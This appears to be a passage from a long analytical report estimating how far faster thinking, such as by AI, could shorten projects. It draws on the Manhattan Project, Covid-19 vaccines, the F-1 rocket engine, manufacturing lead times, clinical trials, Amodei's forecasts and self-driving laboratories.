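In The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, uses Wellerstein's percentages to argue that intelligence achieves little without industry and data. The percentages support his point that brilliant physicists were not enough. They are much weaker evidence of how much time faster physicists would have saved, because they measure shares of the project's cost rather than its duration.

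Putting 4% into Amdahl's formula as *f* gives a maximum speed-up of 1.04 times. An instant design would not have made the uranium bomb arrive any sooner, so this figure is too high for that bomb. It may be too low for the plutonium bomb.

Thinking can also delay a project without adding much to its cost. Los Alamos had spent about $37 million on day-to-day operations by the end of 1945, or roughly $13 million a year. If implosion had taken another year to work out, the plutonium bomb would have been a year late, but the laboratory's share of the project's total cost would have risen only from 4% to a little under 5%, leaving aside the cost of running the plants for longer.

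Much of the spending on plants was also a way to avoid waiting to find out which methods would work. The project built three kinds of uranium enrichment plant, as well as heavy-water plants in case graphite didn't work in the Hanford reactors. Knowing in advance which methods would work could have saved a large part of the budget, but perhaps not much time, because the project was already pursuing them side by side.

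### Covid-19 vaccines

Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, according to the fact-checking site Gigafact. American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December. The table breaks down the 342 days from sequence to authorisation. Its early dates come from Moderna's *Developing COVID-19 Vaccines in Record Time* (2020) and a later Moderna announcement. *Potential of Immune-Related Therapy in COVID-19* and *SARS-CoV-2* give the start dates for the second and third phases of human trials.

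| Step | Dates in 2020 | Days | What the company was mainly waiting for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 11–13 January | 2 | Thinking |
| Making the first batch | 13 January–7 February | 25 | Manufacturing |
| Checking and shipping it | 7–24 February | 17 | Laboratory tests |
| Getting the first trial started | 24 February–16 March | 21 | Approvals and volunteers |
| Phase 1, until phase 2 began | 16 March–29 May | 74 | Volunteers' immune responses |
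| Phase 2, until phase 3 began | 29 May–27 July | 59 | Immune responses and safety data |
| Phase 3, until the application | 27 July–30 November | 126 | Infections and safety data |
| Official review | 30 November–18 December | 18 | Regulators |

People's bodies set the pace of the longest steps. Before starting phase 3, Moderna needed antibody results from phase 1 volunteers who had received both doses, a safety report from phase 2 and evidence of protection in animals. Phase 3 was to include 30,000 adults, who would get two doses 28 days apart. Researchers then followed them for about two months to look for side effects, so even the first volunteers needed about three months. The trial also had to continue until enough volunteers had caught the virus in everyday life. The trial finished sooner than it might have because the pandemic was getting worse.

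If only the two days of design were thinking, *f* is 0.006 and faster thinking would have made almost no difference. A generous estimate would add the 21 days before the first trial and the 18 days of review, assuming that these were all paperwork and that the officials thought as fast as the company. That gives 41 days of thinking, an *f* of 0.12 and a maximum speed-up of 1.14 times.

Vaccines normally take about ten years or longer, so quick design can't explain most of the acceleration. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the US government's auditors on its vaccine programme, describes how companies combined trial phases or ran them at the same time, did some animal studies alongside the human trials, and reused data from other vaccines built in the same way. They still collected early safety and antibody results from small groups before vaccinating thousands of people.

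Companies also began large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked. If a vaccine had failed, its doses would have been worthless, so in some cases the government took on the financial risk. By the end of 2020, it had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing vaccines. Early manufacturing meant that doses were ready when authorisation came, though it did not make authorisation come sooner. Companies had released 63.7 million doses by the end of January 2021.

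The companies shortened the critical path without anyone having to think faster. They did steps side by side, as in the earlier example of ordering equipment before finishing the design. But overlapping steps has limits. One manufacturer told GAO it was waiting four to 12 weeks for supplies that had usually been ready to ship within a week.

Green's *Just break the glass* (2022) reports that the fastest Covid-19 vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, won its first emergency authorisation 326 days after scientists sequenced the virus. By then, more than 70 million people had caught the disease, according to *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022) by CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines. CEPI wants to cut the time to 100 days. Gavi's *Could we get a pandemic vaccine in 100 days?* explains that this would require better timing of trials and reviews, as well as prototype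 vaccines for the main families of viruses. Researchers would make the prototypes before an outbreak, so that some of the slow work would no longer delay the vaccine. ANRS's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026) reports that the 100-day target is still out of reach in many areas.

### The F-1 rocket engine

Thinking and testing were harder to separate in the development of the F-1 engine. Five F-1s lifted the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon, and each burned about three tonnes of kerosene and liquid oxygen a second. A metal plate called the injector sprayed the two liquids into the combustion chamber through thousands of holes. Sometimes the chamber pressure began to swing violently, a problem called combustion instability, which could wreck the engine within milliseconds.

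The manufacturer, Rocketdyne, won the contract in January 1959. By May 1960 it had run 44 full-scale injector tests, 20 of which had become unstable. Engineers thought they had the problem under control until 28 June 1962, when it destroyed an engine. According to NASA's *Stages to Saturn* (2023), the online edition of an official history of the rocket, NASA and Rocketdyne responded by setting up expert groups that drew on industry, government laboratories and universities. Wernher von Braun, who led the rocket's development, wrote in November 1962 that ten years of research had not explained instability well enough to guide the design of a stable injector. Engineers therefore had to rely on "almost a completely empirical approach". They chose a preliminary design in June 1963, and NASA approved the flight version in January 1965. The whole engine qualified for crewed flights in September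 1966.

*Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines* (Oefelein and Yang, 1993) counts about 3,200 full-scale tests over the engine's development. About 2,000 were part of Project First, which NASA and Rocketdyne began in October 1962 to cure combustion instability. The Aircraft Engine Historical Society's *U.S. Manned Rocket Propulsion Evolution* also gives 2,000 tests, but says they covered 210 injector designs. The figure of 210 seems to come from multiplying 14 hole patterns by 15 arrangements of baffles, the copper dividers on the injector's face. Oefelein and Yang list only about 30 combinations, and over 90% of the tests used one pattern and its variants.

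The engineers used theory and small models to choose what to try next, but they still had to test it at full size to find out whether it worked. Research at Princeton suggested that instability was more likely when the fuel burned close to the injector. The engineers enlarged the fuel holes, which moved the burning further away, and for the first time the engine began to recover from disturbances by itself. They also watched combustion through the transparent walls of a small test chamber.

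An engine could run smoothly by chance, so engineers would have needed about 300 trouble-free runs in a row to be 95% sure that fewer than one run in 100 would become unstable. Instead, they set off a small explosive charge inside the running engine and measured how long the pressure took to settle. In early tests the swings lasted more than 1.6 seconds, while the final design recovered in less than a tenth of a second. NASA credits this method with replacing hundreds of firings. Thinking made each test more informative, but the programme still needed about 2,000 of them.

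Project First averaged about 43 tests a month. The firings were short, so most of the time must have gone on making new injectors, preparing the test stands, and studying the results to decide what to change. Faster thinking would shorten only the last of these. The published histories don't record how long that took, so any value of *f* is a guess. If it took 20 to 40% of the 30 months from the loss of the engine to the approved injector, instant thinking would have saved 6 to 12 months.

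Even that might not have brought the Moon landing forward. In April 1965, engineers first fired all five engines together in a test version of the rocket's first stage, two months ahead of schedule. Other parts of the programme could easily have used up any further time saved on the engine.

### Would better early designs have avoided the tests?

These estimates assume that a faster team would have tested the same designs in the same order. A team with more time to think at the start might have chosen a better design and skipped many of the tests. An account in a NASA article by Sonny Morea, who managed the F-1 programme, gives some support for this. His team spent more than three years looking for an answer and found it in an earlier engine, which had a curved injector and did not have the problem. By then it was too late to reshape the F-1's flat injector, so they added baffles.

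Rocketdyne began work on the F-1 with a critical review of previous injectors, and it based its first designs on smaller engines that had worked. The designs failed when the engineers scaled them up. A fast mind could have compared every earlier engine before anyone built any F-1 hardware, but von Braun noted that a cure for one engine usually didn't work in another. The curved injector might therefore have failed at the F-1's size too, and only a full-scale test could have shown whether it worked.

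More thought might not have produced a theory that could replace the tests. In 1967 a senior Rocketdyne engineer said the causes of instability were still not completely understood. In 1993 Oefelein and Yang still considered full-scale tests the largest and most reliable source of information for designers. The thinking done in the three decades between Project First and their review would take a year at 30 times human speed, and the researchers who did it also had better computers and more data.

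### What instant thinking would have saved

The table puts the estimates together. For the bombs, it counts only the design work at Los Alamos.

| Project | Total time | Possible saving from instant thinking | *f* | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium bomb | 35 months | None | 0 | 1 |
| Plutonium bomb | 35 months | Up to 5 months | Up to 0.15 | 1.18 |
| Moderna's vaccine | 342 days | 2 to 41 days | 0.01 to 0.12 | 1.01 to 1.14 |
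| Cure for F-1 instability | 30 months | 6 to 12 months | 0.2 to 0.4 | 1.25 to 1.67 |

The F-1's share is the highest and the least certain. Its engineers had to interpret one round of tests before they could design the next, so thinking was repeatedly on the critical path. The vaccine's designers finished before the long waits began, and the uranium bomb's designers worked while others built the plants.

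Ordinary projects may well be more thought-bound than these crash programmes. A crash programme can put dozens of experts on a problem at once, which already shortens the time spent thinking. A small laboratory with one overworked specialist can't do that, so it would gain more from faster thinking.

Governments also tend to start crash programmes only when they have good reason to believe the goal is achievable, and by then people have already done much of the thinking. Moderna could design its vaccine in two days because researchers had spent years learning how to stabilise the same kind of protein from related viruses. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists in Birmingham, wrote the memorandum that persuaded the British government to take the idea of an atomic bomb seriously. Their argument relied mostly on physics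 that was already published, so faster thinkers might have produced it months earlier. The first bomb came 79 months after the discovery of fission, and 44 of those months had passed before the Manhattan Project began. Experiments and official hesitation account for many of those 44 months, but faster thinking could probably have saved more time then than after building had started.

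## Which waits in manufacturing and medicine cannot be shortened by thinking?

Lead time is the calendar time between ordering or starting something and having it. Governments put their crash programmes at the front of most queues, but an ordinary project has to wait its turn, so its lead time can be much longer than the work requires. Some of the lead time is a physical or biological minimum, such as the hours a component spends in a furnace. Some may be a wait for scarce capacity, such as a factory slot. The rest is delay that rules impose, such as an official review.

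Each part of a wait needs a different remedy. Shortening the minimum requires changing the process, for example by finding a test that needs fewer generations of cells. Extra capacity, better scheduling, or a design that uses less of the scarce item shortens a queue. To shorten a delay caused by rules, someone with authority has to change the rules or hire more officials. Some of these delays also contain a biological minimum. If a regulator asks for two months of safety data, dropping the rule saves two months but loses the data.

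The minimum is usually hard to measure directly, but it can't be longer than the fastest time anyone has achieved.

### Chips, factories and transformers

Manufacturers make chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon that go through hundreds of processing steps. Processing a wafer took about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced chips, according to 2021 figures from the Semiconductor Industry Association quoted on the engineering website EmbeddedRelated. Cutting up the wafer, packaging the chips and testing them could add another six weeks.

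Wafers spend most of their time in the factory waiting in front of machines, so more than six of the 12 weeks are a queue. The machines can cost millions of dollars each, and owners keep them busy to recover the cost. But queues grow quickly as machines approach full use. In the simplest textbook model, where jobs arrive at random and take random lengths of time:

average time at a machine = processing time / (1 − fraction of time the machine is busy)

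A job takes twice its processing time if the machine is busy half the time, and ten times if it is busy 90% of the time. The factory could shorten the wait by accepting fewer orders, but it would then make fewer chips. A good planner could instead shorten the wait without reducing output by making the flow of work more regular.

The gap between average factories and the best ones suggests how much time this might save. Robert Leachman of the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in 2017 that an average factory took 1 to 1.5 days for each layer of a chip's pattern, and the best took 0.8. A chip with 60 layers would therefore take 60 to 90 days in an average factory and 48 in the best. Even at 48 days per chip, a team that needs to test each prototype before designing the next would get only about seven or eight attempts a year, even if it could redesign the chip instantly.

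Building the factory takes much longer. Exyte, a company that builds chip factories, puts the time from permits and design to the first wafers at 38 months in the United States and 34 in Europe, but about 20 for one very large factory in Taiwan, according to Semiconductor Digest. Exyte blames the American delay on slow permits and on builders not working around the clock, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. If the factories are comparable, the physical minimum is at most about 20 months, and the other 18 months in the United States come from rules and working hours.

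A larger sample shows a smaller gap, partly because it leaves out the time before construction. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied 635 chip factories built between 1990 and 2020. TrendForce, a market research firm, reports that the factories took an average of 682 days from groundbreaking to production. The average was 736 days in the United States and 584 in Japan. In the 2010s, the US average rose to 918 days, while Taiwan's was 642, according to Tom's Hardware's *US chip fab construction is among the slowest in the world*.

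The main problem with large power transformers, which change the voltage of electricity at power stations and on the grid, is the queue. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* puts the average lead time at around 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 weeks in 2024. Power Magazine, citing the same firm's survey from the second quarter of 2025, gives 128 weeks, and 144 weeks for the units that connect power stations to the grid. By May 2026, buyers of high-capacity units were waiting up to four years, according to ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026).

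If manufacturers can still build a transformer as fast as they did in 2021, buyers spend at least 78 of the 128 weeks waiting in a queue. This estimate is rough because the surveys may cover different mixes of transformers. The remaining time is hard to cut because manufacturers have to build each large unit for a particular project and test it individually, according to CWIEME Berlin, an industry trade fair. A fast planner might find a way to use smaller or more standard units, but outbidding another buyer for a factory slot just makes that buyer wait longer without increasing the number of transformers produced.

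### How accelerated ageing tests work

A manufacturer that wants to know whether a product will last ten years can't usually wait ten years to find out. It can test the product under harsher conditions and calculate how long the same damage would take in normal use. For chips, a common test runs them at 125°C for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Many kinds of chemical damage speed up with heat according to the Arrhenius equation, which gives:

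acceleration = exp[(*E*/*k*) × (1/*T* in use − 1/*T* in the test)]

Temperatures *T* are in kelvins, *k* is Boltzmann's constant, and *E* is the activation energy, which measures how strongly the damage depends on temperature. If *E* is 0.7 electronvolts and the chip normally runs at 55°C, it ages 78 times faster in the test. Six weeks in the oven then represent nearly nine years of use.

The result depends heavily on *E*. If the true value is 0.5, heat speeds up failure only 22 times, and the test represents about two and a half years. Engineers can estimate *E* by testing at several temperatures, but the cooler tests take longer. The chip may also fail in a way that heat doesn't speed up. For example, a hot, dry oven can drive off the moisture that would have corroded the metal in normal use. Heat can also cause failures that normal use wouldn't, such as when a plastic part softens at a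 temperature it would never reach outside the laboratory.

Fatigue tests repeat a load until the material cracks. If a wind turbine blade has to survive five million bends and swings once every two seconds, the test takes 116 days of continuous running. Engineers can shorten the test by bending the blade further on each swing. In some fibre composites, the number of bends to failure falls with roughly the tenth power of the load, so a 10% higher load would cut the test to about 45 days. But if they raise the load too far, the blade may break in a way it never would in service.

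A fatigue test of the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, gave a misleading result. A test section of the cabin survived more than 16,000 pressure cycles, but in 1954 two Comets broke up in flight after about 1,290 and 900 flights. Engineers had earlier tested the section's strength at a much higher pressure, which stretched the metal around the weak points and made it more resistant to fatigue than the metal in the passenger aircraft. The engineers knew how they had treated the test section, so someone might have noticed the problem by thinking about it, but investigators confirmed the cause by pressurising a complete Comet in a water tank until it failed.

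### Why clinical trials take years

In medicine, much of the lead time is spent observing what happens to people. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* uses data from 2011 to 2020 to give the following times for drugs that went from the first phase of human trials to approval.

| Stage | Purpose | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Check safety and find a tolerable dose | 2.3 |
| Phase 2 | Look for early signs that the drug works | 3.6 |
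| Phase 3 | Compare it with a placebo or existing treatment in many patients | 3.3 |
| Official review | Decide whether to approve it | 1.3 |
| Total | | 10.5 |

More recent figures are similar. *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026), by IQVIA, a company that runs clinical trials, puts the median time from first human trial to approval at 10 years in 2025. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) reports that it was 9.7 years in 2023 and 8.9 in 2024.

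Wong, Mooghali and colleagues found shorter times in *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times* (2023), which covers 340 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2015 to 2022. The median time from permission to start human testing to approval was 8.3 years for drugs that used none of the agency's programmes to speed up development, and 7.0 years for those that used at least one. All these samples leave out drugs that failed.

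Rule changes have shortened reviews more clearly than any other part of the path. Until 1992, the median FDA review took 26.6 months, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*. A new law then let the agency charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, and the median was 9.9 months in the period up to 2022. An instant review would now save only 1.3 years of the 10.5-year path in the table, making it 1.14 times faster.

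The length of a trial depends on how long it takes to recruit patients, how long researchers follow them, and how many events, such as deaths or relapses, the analysis needs. Suppose a trial asks whether a cancer drug helps more patients survive for five years. Recruitment takes 16.3 months, the typical time in 2025 according to Applied Clinical Trials. Researchers then have to follow the last patient for 60 months. If they also spend six months designing and preparing the trial and three months analysing the results, the whole trial takes just over 85 months.

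Instant design and analysis would make this trial at most 1.12 times faster. If the researchers could also recruit ten times as fast, by working with many more hospitals, the trial would still take nearly 62 months, because the question it addresses requires at least five years of follow-up.

A different question can have a shorter answer. If researchers compare how quickly patients die in each group, they can stop once enough have died. For two groups of equal size, a standard approximation gives the number of deaths they need:

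deaths = 4 × 7.85 / (ln *h*)²

Here *h* is the death rate with the drug divided by the rate without it. The figure 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The trial needs about 380 deaths if the drug cuts the death rate by a quarter, but only about 65 if the drug halves it.

Enrolling more patients also shortens this wait. If 15% of the surviving patients die each year, a trial with 1,000 patients takes about 2.9 years after recruitment to reach 380 deaths, while one with 2,000 takes about 1.3 years. Neither trial would show whether the benefit lasts five years.

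Thought can also help researchers choose the right patients. *An appraisal of drug development timelines in the Era of precision oncology* compares cancer drugs matched to particular patients, for example by a tumour mutation, with unmatched ones. Human testing took a median of 58.8 months for the matched drugs and 93.5 for the others, while review took about six months for both. Matching might not explain the whole difference, since researchers may already understand the cancers that the matched drugs treat better than other cancers.

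### Surrogate endpoints

Researchers can avoid some of the follow-up by measuring a surrogate endpoint, an early sign expected to predict what patients care about. A tumour may shrink within weeks, whereas it can take years to learn whether patients live longer. The FDA's accelerated approval programme lets companies apply for approval with this evidence and finish the longer studies afterwards. Wong and colleagues found that drugs in this programme took a median of 4.9 years from the start of human testing to the application, compared with 7.2 years for drugs that used no special programme. One lung cancer drug, adagrasib, took 2.9 years, according to *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs*.

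The 2.3-year gap probably overstates how much time surrogates save, because companies tend to use accelerated approval for drugs that look unusually promising. In HIV, though, surrogates have worked very well. Researchers showed in the 1990s that drugs that kept the amount of virus in the blood low also kept patients alive, so later trials could measure the virus instead of waiting for deaths.

One of the worst failures of a surrogate involved heart drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats but increased deaths. People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors in the 1980s gave them these drugs. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo. It included only patients whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs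 had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

In 2008 the FDA gave accelerated approval to bevacizumab for advanced breast cancer because it delayed tumour growth. Later trials found a smaller delay and no evidence that patients lived longer, and the agency withdrew the approval in 2011.

A fast mind could search old trials for better surrogates, and might have been more suspicious of using the suppression of irregular heartbeats as one. But learning how well a surrogate predicts survival takes at least a few long trials. A drug that works in a new way may also make the surrogate unreliable, because it can change the surrogate without changing the disease, or do harm that the surrogate doesn't measure.

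### Amodei's "compressed 21st century"

The forecast of a century of biological progress in five to ten years comes from Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each at ten to 100 times human speed. Such an AI would be more capable than a sped-up human-level AI, but he still rejects the idea that it would transform the world within days.

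Amodei suggests asking how much extra intelligence helps with a given task, and lists five factors that limit the benefit:

- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells and animals take time to respond, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- The necessary data may not exist, as in particle physics.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly better than people can.
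- Laws, habits and the need to avoid harming people rule out some shortcuts.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

He expects these factors to hold AI back most at first. Later, AI could get around some of them, for example by developing cell tests that replace slower animal tests.

Amodei thinks a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools and techniques, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He believes AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few researchers tend to make them, which suggests that skill matters more than lengthy trial and error. Many could also have come sooner. For example, biologists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. But Amodei doubts that AI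 could fit a century of progress into a single year, because too many experiments would have to work the first time.

A tenfold increase in discoveries wouldn't immediately produce ten times as many treatments. Suppose AI makes discoveries at a steady rate, and each leads to a treatment that enters human trials right away. The table shows what share of those treatments would be approved by the end of the period if every trial succeeded.

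| Time from first human trial to approval | Approved after 5 years | Approved after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years, the industry median in 2025 | None | None |
| 7 years, the median with an FDA programme for faster development | None | 30% |
| 1 year, Amodei's assumption | 80% | 90% |

Amodei's forecast for medicine therefore depends on trials becoming far shorter. He argues that trials are slow today largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect a benefit. The calculation above supports him, since detecting a halving of the death rate requires about a sixth as many deaths as detecting a cut of a quarter. He also points to the Covid-19 vaccines as evidence that a very effective product can get through trials in about a year.

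Even a large treatment effect doesn't shorten the wait for late relapses or side effects. Testing ten times as many treatments might require ten times as many volunteers, and recruiting volunteers already takes more than a year. Many of the trials could run in parallel only if hospitals had room for them.

Ageing is the hardest case. A person's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years in later life. If a drug halved the speed of ageing from the first dose, the risk would double every 16 years instead. After five years, the death rate among people taking the drug would be only about 19% lower than among people who weren't. Amodei thinks AI might double the human lifespan within five to ten years, but he acknowledges in a footnote that people might not know by then that it had. He hopes for reliable biological markers of ageing, which would be surrogates and need the same kind of checking.

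Amodei says that the economist Tyler Cowen and the writer Matt Yglesias have raised the concern that better intelligence would add little because of missing data and social obstacles, though he doesn't think either fully holds that view. The senior researchers whom Hebenstreit and colleagues surveyed mostly doubted that experiments could go 25 times faster even with excellent robots, but Amodei's forecast requires only about a tenfold speedup overall.

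Others think Amodei is too cautious. One commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion, objects that he neglects how much more powerful AI might become after reaching the level he describes, and asks how anyone could be confident that most of his bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided. That question is reasonable for delays caused by queues and rules, which people have shortened before. It is less persuasive for biological minimums, because a substitute for five years of follow-up is hard to trust until someone has compared it with results from the full five years.

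### AI-designed drugs so far

AI seems to have shortened the work before human trials. *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* gives an older industry estimate that discovery and laboratory testing typically took 5.5 years, and trials, review and launch another eight. Insilico Medicine, which uses AI to design drugs, reported taking about 30 months to go from looking for a biological target to the first phase of trials with rentosertib, its drug for a lung-scarring disease. That is a little over twice as fast as the older estimate. If the later stages still took eight years, the whole path would be 1.3 times faster, and even instant discovery and laboratory testing would make it only 1.7 times faster.

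In June 2025, researchers published the full results of a trial in which 71 patients took rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks. Patients on the highest dose gained some lung capacity on average, while those on placebo lost a little. Lung capacity is a surrogate for survival, and a larger, longer trial is needed to find out whether the benefit lasts.

There is still little evidence from large numbers of drugs. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75% of phase 1 programmes that used AI at small and young drug companies succeeded over the latest three years, well above the rate for similar companies' other programmes. In phase 2, the two groups had about the same success rate, and there weren't yet enough phase 3 results to compare. Roland cautions that the sample is relatively small, and the companies that use AI may differ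 in other ways.

This pattern makes sense if AI is better at designing safe molecules than at working out what causes a disease. Most of the programmes used AI to design a molecule, usually for an already known target. Phase 1 mainly tests whether the molecule is safe, while phase 2 begins to test whether acting on the target helps patients. Even if each trial takes as long as before, raising the phase 1 success rate from 50% to 75% would let a company get the same number of drugs into phase 2 with a third fewer phase 1 trials.

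Roland found no effect on overall development speed, but it's too early to expect one. A typical drug approved in 2025 entered human trials around 2015, when hardly anyone was designing drugs with AI.

Shortening the gaps between trials is a more promising way to save time soon. These gaps grew by three months in 2025, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). An IQVIA executive writing in Applied Clinical Trials attributes such gaps to late decisions, slow handovers and teams that aren't ready for the next phase. A company that thought faster could draft phase 3 plans for several possible phase 2 results while phase 2 was still running, then choose one on the day the results came in.

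## How far can automated laboratories and better experimental design shorten experiments?

Laboratory experiments are often easier to shorten than clinical trials, because nobody has to follow patients for years. Researchers can run fewer, better-chosen experiments, run more of them in parallel, make each one faster, or replace some with simulations. Suppose the 60 days of experiments in the earlier 100-day project are 60 one-day tests, run one after another.

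| Change | Tests | Days | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 | |
| Choose tests so well that a third as many are enough | 20 | 20 | Thought, and results to learn from |
| Run ten tests at a time | 60 | 6 | Ten sets of equipment |
| Cut each test to four hours and work day and night | 60 | 10 | Robots, and a process that can go faster |
| Simulate first and drop the less promising half | 30 | 30 | A reliable simulation |

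These savings don't simply multiply. A team often has to see one result to choose the next test well, so it can't run all the tests at once.

### Choosing the most informative test

In statistics, optimal design means working out in advance which experiments will reveal the most. In the Bayesian version, researchers start with a prior, which gives each hypothesis a probability. For each experiment they could run, they work out how likely each result is and how far it would narrow down the hypotheses. They run the experiment that offers the most information for its cost, update the probabilities with Bayes' theorem, and repeat the process.

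Suppose exactly one of 64 samples contains a contaminant, every sample is equally suspect, and a test takes a week. The test also works on mixtures, and it never gives a wrong answer. If *p* is the probability of a positive result, the expected information from one test is:

information = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits

Finding the one positive sample among 64 takes six bits of information (log₂ 64). A test of a single sample yields only 0.12 bits on average, because it will almost certainly come back negative. A test of 32 samples mixed together yields one bit, the most any yes-or-no test can give.

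Testing the samples one at a time takes about 32 tests on average, or more than seven months. Halving the number of suspect samples with each test, as with the 1,000 ingredients earlier, takes six tests, or six weeks.

The team can also run all six tests in the same week. It numbers the samples from 0 to 63 and writes each number as six binary digits. The first mixture contains every sample whose first digit is 1, the second contains every sample whose second digit is 1, and so on. If sample 37 (100101 in binary) contains the contaminant, mixtures one, four and six test positive and the others test negative. Reading each positive as 1 and each negative as 0 gives the sample's number.

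This saves seven months without speeding up the test. It doesn't require fast thinking either, since anyone who knows the method can plan the mixtures in an afternoon.

The method assumes that exactly one sample is contaminated and that every test is accurate. If samples 5 and 33 both contain the contaminant, the six mixtures give the same results as if only sample 37 did. The team would discover the mistake only by testing sample 37 separately, which takes another week. There are 2,016 possible pairs, so finding two contaminated samples takes at least 11 tests. If each test is wrong one time in ten, all six are right only 53% of the time, and the team needs about twice as many tests to be confident. Mixing can also dilute the contaminant until the test misses it.

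Prior knowledge can reduce the number of tests. Suppose one sample came from a damaged container, and the team thinks there is a 50% chance that it is the contaminated one. If the team tests that sample separately first, the search ends there half the time and otherwise takes about six more tests, so the average is four. This is an adaptive design, in which each choice depends on earlier results. It saves two tests on average compared with testing the six mixtures in parallel, but it takes an average of four weeks instead of one, and sometimes seven. It therefore suits a team with expensive tests better than a team in a hurry.

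### Bayesian optimisation

Many experiments look for the best recipe rather than the true hypothesis. Bayesian optimisation applies similar reasoning to this problem. A statistical model uses the recipes tested so far to predict how well each untested one will perform, and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. A common rule is to test the recipe with the highest expected improvement over the best result so far. If the best result is *b* and the model predicts *m* with a standard deviation of *d*:

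expected improvement = (*m* − *b*) × Φ(*z*) + *d* × φ(*z*), where *z* = (*m* − *b*)/*d*

Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and the density of the standard normal distribution. Suppose the best recipe so far gives a yield of 80%. The model predicts 81% for recipe A, with a standard deviation of one point, and 75% for recipe B, with a standard deviation of ten. The expected improvement is 1.1 points for A and 2.0 for B. The rule picks B because, although B will probably yield less than A, it has a reasonable chance of yielding much more.

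If the laboratory can test ten recipes at once, the algorithm has to choose all ten before any results are in. It can avoid near-duplicates, but a one-at-a-time search would still have skipped some of the ten. A search that needs 30 tests one at a time might need 60 in batches of ten. If each test takes a day, the batched search still finishes in six days instead of 30.

### What the acceleration factor measures

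In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses each experiment, robots carry it out, and the result informs the next choice. Researchers often report the benefit of these choices as an acceleration factor, which is the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a given result divided by the number the software needs. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies and found acceleration factors from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6.

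Speeding up the experiments by a factor of 6 would cut the 60 days of one-at-a-time tests to 10. With instant thinking as well, the 100-day project would be 10 times faster, compared with 1.67 times if the experiments stayed the same. If the experiments sped up by a factor of only 1.3, the project would be 2.2 times faster, even with instant thinking.

The median probably overstates what a skilled team would gain. Of the 33 factors that Adesiji and colleagues list, 19 compare the algorithm with random search, which no competent chemist would use. Only seven come from two sets of real experiments. The others come from replaying a table of old results or from a computer model.

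Only two of the 33 comparisons involve people, and both give a factor of 1.3. In one, experts needed 13 or 14 tries to find the best temperature for a synthesis, while the algorithm needed ten. This was an easy problem for people because temperature was the only variable. In the other, on electrolytes, random search needed slightly fewer tests than people did, and a Bayesian method needed a sixth as many as random search. People are therefore not always harder to beat than random search.

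Another study in the review compared an optimiser with 50 expert chemists trying to raise the yield of a reaction. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, presumably because they could use their knowledge of chemistry. By the 15th experiment the optimiser was ahead on average, and within 50 experiments it had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found. Chemists can also use an optimiser, so much of this benefit is available without faster thinking.

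An acceleration factor compares numbers of experiments, not days. Random search doesn't use earlier results to choose tests, so a laboratory with enough equipment can run them all at once. Suppose random search needs 600 tests and an algorithm that runs one test at a time needs 100. On equipment that handles 96 tests at a time, random search takes seven rounds and the algorithm takes 100. The algorithm has an acceleration factor of 6 but would finish much later unless it also ran tests in batches.

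Adesiji and colleagues found that acceleration factors tend to rise with the number of variables in the search. The algorithm's lead over random search, measured by the quality of the best result so far, was usually greatest after ten to 20 experiments per variable and then shrank. The team's simulations suggest that noisy measurements make a complicated search much longer, so a more precise instrument can sometimes save more time than a better algorithm.

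### Inside the A-Lab

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California makes inorganic powders. Before the A-Lab's best-known study, Berkeley Lab's *Meet the Autonomous Lab of the Future* (2023) said the A-Lab could process 50 to 100 times as many samples as a person. In the study, it ran 353 experiments in 17 days, or about 21 a day. At that pace, the claimed ratio holds only if a person needs two to five days per sample.

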